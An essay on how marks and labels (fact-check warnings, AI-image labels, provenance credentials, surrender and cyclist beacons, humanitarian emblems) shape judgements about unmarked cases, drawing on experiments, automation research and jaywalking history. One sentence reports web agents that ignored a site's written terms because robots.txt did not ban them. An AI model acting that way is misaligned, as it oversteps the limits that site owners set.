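Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of the true ones and half of the false ones, never make mistakes, and put a warning on every false headline they find. Out of 100 headlines, 25 get a warning. The other 75 consist of 50 true ones and 25 false ones that nobody checked, so a headline without a warning is true with probability two thirds. A reader is right to trust it more than before, but will also trust the 25 unchecked false headlines more. If the fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they examine, only unchecked headlines are left unmarked,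 and the probability that an unmarked headline is true returns to one half.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw "disputed" warnings on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered ratings by 0.032, while headlines without warnings were rated 0.011 higher than those in a group that saw no warnings. This increase was about the same for true and false headlines. Of the participants asked about headlines without a warning, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

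In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When a large red "FALSE" stamp appeared on three quarters of the false headlines, that fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones. The rise occurred even though the instructions explained that an unstamped headline might not have been checked.

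Whether warnings reduce the total sharing of false news depends on what share of false headlines carry them. In the second experiment, a stamp cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase the total sharing of false news. The true threshold is probably lower, because a missing stamp should raise sharing less when stamps are rarer and people have less reason to think that fact-checkers have looked at everything.

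### Labels on AI images

Unlike a fact-checker's warning, an "AI-generated" label indicates where a picture came from, not whether the claim beside it is true. Viewers can still draw conclusions from a missing label, and the labelling laws now in force will make labels more common.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six genuine photographs. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI images. Belief that the pictured event had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations when an image was labelled, whether the label read "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The rise was statistically significant for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, though the sample was too small to establish a difference between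 the two.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU to judge true and false claims, some illustrated with AI images and some with human-made ones. Participants rejected 84.9% of the false claims illustrated with AI images when those images were labelled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But labelling the AI images also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

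Other experiments have had conflicting results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, because two effects cancelled out. Seeing labels made people infer that an unlabelled image was authentic, but it also made them more suspicious of images in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from labelled to unlabelled text headlines. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' own study did show some general suspicion of images. In a group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% still said they had noticed AI images without one.

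The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found little effect on unlabelled AI images, and most of the spillover they found was to genuine photographs. More trust in a genuine photograph is welcome if its caption is true but harmful if the caption is false, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made this kind of deception more effective.

People also interpret a label according to what they believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI. Presenting them as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles.

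Even the direct effect of labels varies with what researchers measure. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a probability sample of British adults and found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people who knew that an AI had written a policy message were no less persuaded by it. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which labels made false posts about science more credible and accurate ones less credible. A platform therefore can't assume that labeling a post will reduce its influence, let alone predict how the label will affect the posts around it.

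### Genuine pictures without a credential

Marks for authentic content can cause the opposite mistake, in which people dismiss something genuine because it has no credential. Pennycook and colleagues found a mild form of this when they added "TRUE" stamps to their second experiment. The stamps eliminated the implied truth effect, as the model predicted, but they also lowered the odds that people would share an unstamped headline by about 20% compared with the group that saw no stamps.

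Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) show that such suspicion can harm a news organisation. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Many readers thought the real photograph was synthetic. This belief reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality by about 10 percentage points. The experiment didn't test missing credentials directly, and readers who already distrust an outlet may be more likely to think its pictures are fake. But it suggests that a genuine picture can lose much of its value once people doubt it.

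The problem could grow as credentials become more common. Suppose nine out of ten pictures of an event are genuine and no fake has a credential. If 10% of the genuine pictures have one, a picture without one is still genuine 89% of the time. If 90% have one, the figure drops to 47%. A careful editor who knows only these figures would then judge the picture from the witness with an old phone to be probably fake rather than probably genuine, even though she has done nothing different.

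### When to leave the default open

A protective mark should have an open default when many of those entitled to the mark lack it, or when a mistake would be grave and irreversible. The default should also be open when an opponent can easily strip the mark, because under a closed default, stripping the mark would also remove the protection. All three conditions hold for people in war. An open default also suits photographs, because most genuine ones still have no credential.

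Refusing anything without a mark can work when one organisation issues the marks, controls everything that enters and can quickly correct a mistake. An office can refuse visitors who don't have a pass because reception can issue one in a minute. A newspaper could likewise require credentials from its staff photographers, as long as it doesn't apply that rule to pictures from the public.

Open defaults create a lot of work because somebody has to judge all the unmarked cases. If a platform receives ten million pictures a day and 90% have no provenance record, spending one minute on each of those would take nearly 19,000 people working eight-hour days. AI models could do most of that work, but with the error rates that made marks attractive. The platform could also leave most pictures unjudged and tell viewers "no record found", which would at least avoid implying that it had checked them.

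An open default also helps some cheats. Someone can strip the AI mark from a fake and have it treated as unknown, whereas a closed default might have kept it off the front page. In war, an army that holds fire whenever a person's status is in doubt will let some fighters escape, and they may later kill its soldiers. The law presumes civilian status despite that risk because the alternative is to kill people for not wearing a mark that it never required.

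## Cases and people that marks leave out

Some things have no mark only because nobody has made one. For example, many maps made for cars don't yet show cycle paths well enough, according to CONEBI's *Role of C ITS CCAM for the Road Safety of Cyclists* (2024), a paper from the European bicycle industry. A survey team could fix that, but surveying roads can't show whether the cyclist ahead of a car is about to turn.

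A *hard case* is one where the right treatment depends on context that is missing from the marks or recorded wrongly in them. Better coverage would settle the cycle paths but not the turning cyclist. One test of whether it can settle a hard case is whether an honest, well-informed issuer could have stated the right answer in advance.

### When a genuine mark isn't enough

When a police officer waves a car past a working red light, the car should go. A city could mark most cases like this by giving officers transmitters that send a signed "proceed" message to nearby cars. That might have helped the Waymo that lost sight of the officer directing it. But a lorry driver who waves traffic round his jackknifed trailer has no transmitter and no authority, and it is still usually sensible to follow him.

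A genuine photograph with a false caption is harder to deal with, because its provenance record doesn't show that the caption is false. Suppose somebody posts a picture, taken this morning, of an ambulance outside a school and writes that there has been a shooting, when a pupil had fainted. The record would give the right date and place. A fact-checker could add a warning, but only after phoning the school, so the warning would store a judgement that a person had already made.

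Suppose an army says that fighters are using a marked hospital as a base. The hospital can't display anything that disproves the accusation, because a hospital with a mortar team in its courtyard could display the same thing. If a neutral inspector certified on Monday that nobody was firing from the building, that would be weak evidence by Thursday. Somebody has to look at recent evidence, distinguish wounded fighters in beds from active ones, and give a warning if the hospital has lost its protection.

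### A soldier trying to surrender

Surrender looks easier to mark, since a soldier who gives up wants the enemy to know. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) sets out what a machine would have to recognise. The soldier must intend to stop fighting, to submit to the enemy's control, and to signal this so clearly that missing the signal would be negligent or unreasonable. If he means it, giving the signal is the surrender, much as saying "I promise" is the promise. From then on nobody may attack him unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

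Sparrow considers giving military units a "surrender beacon", a transmitter that sends an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier, let alone for militias and insurgents. A weapon would still have to recognise raised hands unless armies made the beacon the only way to surrender to a machine, in which case a soldier with a flat battery couldn't surrender to one. An unconscious soldier couldn't switch on a beacon, though Brehm notes that the law already protects people left defenceless by wounds, unconsciousness or shipwreck.

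Even if everyone had a beacon, the signal would show only that somebody had pressed a button. Troops could press it whenever a weapon came near and start fighting again once the weapon had gone. Honest surrenders would be a problem too, because an autonomous weapon probably can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks people who surrender may take up arms again after a reasonable time if no soldiers are near enough to collect them. Armies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

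Machines have a better chance of recognizing surrender where a clear convention already exists. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Sparrow thinks that using autonomous weapons only in settings like these is the most promising of the policies he considers, though he admits that it doesn't solve the problem of feigned surrender.

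Part of Sparrow's pessimism is out of date. He wrote that reliable object recognition by a moving machine in natural light was beyond the best computer vision, but current models are far better at it. Telling a real intention from a faked one remains difficult for both people and machines. Sparrow leaves open the moral question of how reliable a machine has to be. If the aim is to reduce the evils of war, a machine that matches the actual record of human soldiers is good enough. But soldiers are sometimes careless, so one could argue that the standard should instead be the reasonable effort an army owes a person who has surrendered, whether it sends a soldier or a robot. One could even demand near-perfection, since a machine's performance has no obvious upper limit.

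Commanders can avoid much of the problem by limiting how long a weapon operates on its own. A heavy torpedo may take 40 minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship surrenders during that time, Sparrow calls its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, because whoever fired could see no sign of surrender. A commander is harder to excuse if the weapon roams a wide area and picks its own targets, because nobody has checked whether any particular crew has surrendered.

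### Whether marks weaken judgement

If marks take care of the easy cases, they might make the hard ones more dangerous. This displacement argument has three steps:

1. Designers invest less in machine judgement, because marks already handle most cases.
2. Tests contain few hard cases, so nobody notices how badly the machine handles them.
3. The people who are supposed to take over in a hard case get too little practice to do it well.

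There is little evidence for the first step. The League of Michigan Bicyclists' *B2V Tech* (2022) reports that Argo AI, a self-driving car company, was trying to avoid relying on cyclists' beacons. General-purpose models also became much better at interpreting unprepared evidence while marking schemes were spreading, so marks can't have stopped investment in judgement overall. But marks can still displace judgement that a machine already has. The web agents that disregarded a site's written terms after finding no ban in robots.txt were able to read those terms.

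Marks can raise a machine's overall score without improving its results on hard cases. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, 20 of them hard, and a machine gets half the hard ones and 5% of the rest wrong. It scores 94.1%. If marks eliminate all the errors on easy cases, the score rises to 99%, but the machine still fails half the hard ones. Some tests leave out unmarked cases entirely. Guo and colleagues did this when they compared image detectors, assuming that every AI image had a watermark. Researchers can also neglect hard cases when marks aren't involved. PBIC, an American information centre on walking and cycling, cites a 2017 analysis of 432 articles about automated vehicles, of which fewer than 20 discussed pedestrians or cyclists.

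*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic source for the third step. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the controls like a beginner when an unusual fault calls for more skill than normal.

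The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but someone who responds to an alarm may have to act at once. Operators can't solve this by watching more closely, because even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a screen where little happens for only about half an hour. Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the hard parts of the operator's job harder "by taking away the easy parts of his task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

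Her paper is mainly theoretical and discusses automation in general rather than marks. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the same problems persisted. Two recent examples also suggest dependence on machines. Ships' crews have few practical alternatives when satellite navigation fails, and some of the staff involved in the Minab strike expected software to flag old data. But neither example compares the same people's skills before and after they began to rely on a machine, so neither can show that they lost any.

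The argument is also stronger for some jobs than others. A remote operator who takes control of a car twice a year will probably lose skill, but a reviewer who receives all of a platform's unmarked pictures sees hard cases all day and may well improve. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice.

Defenders of marks can reply that marks free people's attention for the hard cases. A reviewer with 480 cases in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If marks settle 400 of them, the other 80 can have six minutes each. But this works only if the reviewer accepts the marked cases without rechecking them. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. The extra time also disappears if the employer replaces six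 reviewers with one.

A company with twenty review teams could test the displacement argument by introducing marks in ten of them, chosen at random, and slipping the same unmarked hard cases into every team's work each month. If the teams with marks began to make more mistakes on those cases than the other teams, that would support the argument, while fewer mistakes would support the defenders of marks. The company should also record staffing and the time spent on each case, to tell whether any decline comes from lost skill or from job cuts.

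In the meantime, employers could adapt one of Bainbridge's remedies, which is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A platform, for example, could hide the marks on some of its reviewers' cases.

### What simplification discards

The political scientist James C. Scott argued that officials who manage a place from a distance record the few facts they need, and then often change the place to match their records. In his best-known example, German scientific foresters who wanted timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew well, but later ones did worse because they had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. Local people also lost places to graze animals and gather firewood. Scott objected that such plans discard the practical knowledge people gain from living and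 working in a place.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* describes a neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with very few marked crossings, where people expect to cross anywhere and often use eye contact with drivers to work out who goes first. A map of the marked crossings would leave out most of what a driver there needs to know. If driverless cars gave way only at those crossings, residents would have to abandon their custom.

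The analogy fails when a mark changes nothing else. A barcode doesn't stop a shopper from reading the rest of the label, and people in Durham can still talk about the Guilford road. Machines can also learn things a distant official would miss. A capable model with enough video of the Cambridge street could probably learn how people cross it, although someone would have to keep the video up to date.

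Scott's objection is strongest when people have to change their behaviour to suit the marks. *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere* (Corriero, 2021) raises a similar worry about Floridi's enveloped world, where people might become predictable agents who only react to their surroundings. People on American streets had to change their behaviour in a similar way a century ago, for the benefit of drivers rather than machines.

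### How jaywalking became an offence

Before 1920, people in American cities crossed the street wherever they wished, walked in it and let their children play there. Most judges defended their right to do so, as Norton (2007) shows in *Street Rivals*. Cars made these uses of the street dangerous. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

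In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The car trade paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The historian Peter Norton says the industry learned from the episode that it had to persuade people to see streets as places for cars, where pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

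Ridicule helped get pedestrians to use crosswalks. A "jay" was an ignorant country person, so a jaywalker was somebody who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motor clubs and safety campaigns popularized the term and applied it to people who crossed in the wrong place. Boy Scouts handed out warning cards, and San Francisco put pedestrians through mock trials in the street. In a New York parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. Some people resisted, including a Michigan couple who collected about 15 warning cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks.

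Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, and other cities later copied a Los Angeles traffic ordinance that gave cars priority. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes a campaign to change laws, social norms and engineering standards. By 1930 pedestrians had lost much of their claim to the street.

The best defence of such rules is that they save lives. Maya Pindeus, whose company models pedestrian behaviour for driverless cars, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that public campaigns against jaywalking had helped cut pedestrian deaths in Germany from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. The campaigns may well have contributed, but cars, roads and emergency medicine also changed a lot in those 46 years.

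### Asking pedestrians to be predictable

In 2018 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng asked pedestrians to be "lawful" and "considerate" around driverless cars. His fund had invested in the driverless-car company Drive.AI. He argued that people had always adapted to new kinds of transport, and had learned not to stand on railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses because children might run out.

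The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that Ng's call for people to change their behaviour around self-driving cars made every bystander responsible for the cars' shortcomings. If governments could change everyone's behaviour just by asking, he wrote, they could prevent most road deaths today without any new cars. Ng's school-bus example also undermines his argument, because drivers adapt to school buses so that children can be unpredictable and survive.

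An Uber test car had killed a woman in Arizona a few months earlier as she walked her bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. According to the preliminary report, the car's sensors detected her, but its software dismissed the detection as a probable false alarm. She was readable enough to the car, but its judgement failed. Uber and Waymo both said they wanted their cars to cope with the world as it was. Waymo's cars now carry passengers on city streets without pedestrians having been retrained, although the cars still have trouble with construction closures.

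Ng also said, correctly, that safety depends on more than the quality of the AI. No car, however good its software, can stop instantly for someone who jumps out from behind a van. It is reasonable to ask people not to do that, as it already is with human drivers, but much less reasonable to ask them to give up safe, ordinary behaviour because one company's software can't interpret it.

### Beacons for cyclists

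Cyclists can also make themselves easier to detect by carrying a transmitter. In November 2026 the navigation app Waze began showing drivers a moving icon for nearby cyclists, using location data from the riders' Garmin devices (road.cc, *A safer riding environment*, 2026). The feature is optional and hides riders' identities and routes, according to *Waze's new Garmin-powered feature could make roads a lot safer for cyclists* (Sood, 2026). But riders need a compatible device and have to let a company process their location.

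Some cyclists fear that beacons won't stay optional. Streetsblog's *Wear a Sensor Everywhere Just to Stay Alive?* (2018) attacked a bicycle-industry representative for suggesting that riders might have to carry sensors so that self-driving cars could detect them. The National Association of City Transportation Officials had called it non-negotiable that such cars operate safely without external sensors. When the United States included beacons in its 2021 infrastructure bill, the British cycle insurer ETA complained that the devices made victims responsible for their own safety.

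Defenders can reply that a beacon works around a blind corner, where a camera can't see, and that many cyclists want one. ITS America (2020) lists the League of American Bicyclists among the groups that opposed a government plan for the radio band that such alerts use. Bikerumor reports that the League and People for Bikes, another advocacy group, sit on the advisory committee of an industry coalition that promotes the technology. Planetizen's *How Vehicle-to-Everything Tech Can Protect Cyclists* (2024) reports a supporter's view that beacons don't replace separate bicycle lanes, and that not having a beacon shouldn't be a reason to blame a cyclist for a crash.

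That is a strong case for letting people carry beacons, but it doesn't show how beacons affect people without them. Suppose one cyclist in ten has a beacon, all ten start with the same risk, and a beacon halves its owner's risk. Injuries fall by 5%. But if drivers start to assume that no alert means no cyclist, the risk to the other nine could rise, and a rise of about 5.6% would cancel the gain. Waze and Garmin could help to show whether this happens by publishing crash rates for riders with and without the alerts.

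The city, rather than the cyclist, could also pay for the equipment. The League of Michigan Bicyclists describes a prototype road sign that detects cyclists with cameras, laser sensors and Bluetooth, and flashes a warning. Such a sign could send cars the same message as a beacon on behalf of riders who don't have one. A child on a borrowed bike would then get the same protection as someone with an expensive watch, though only near the sign.

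### Aid workers and photographers

Most international aid organisations that provide medical care use their own logos, even when they could get permission to use the red cross or red crescent, according to Fainchtein and colleagues. Many have worked in an area for years before a war begins, and their unarmed staff depend on local people knowing who they are. Customary law requires fighters to protect a hospital marked with such a logo as they would one marked with a red cross, if they can reasonably understand that the logo has a humanitarian medical purpose.

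A weapon that recognised only the official emblems would pressure these organisations to give up the logo their neighbours know, or to display an official emblem beside it. Its makers could instead train it to recognise the logos, but there are many, and anyone can print one. The defenders' best reply is that a digital emblem could work alongside any logo. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that the standard could one day cover other humanitarian organisations and the press. Each organisation would still have to pay for the system and decide whether being easier to find was worth the risk. Organisations that put emblems on their servers face the same decision.

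Photographers can face a similar choice. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner needs the public to believe the footage but needs the soldiers not to find out who filmed it. A provenance record can identify the photographer even when it omits their name. If each camera signs with its own certificate, anyone who finds the same certificate on an anonymous video and on a photographer's public website can connect the two. The exact time and place may also reveal who was filming.

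The photographer can remove the whole record, but as credentials become common, editors will grow more suspicious of pictures without them. A news agency could check the original, delete the camera's record and sign the footage in its own name. The public would then have to rely on the agency's judgement, and the photographer would have to trust the agency to keep her name secret.
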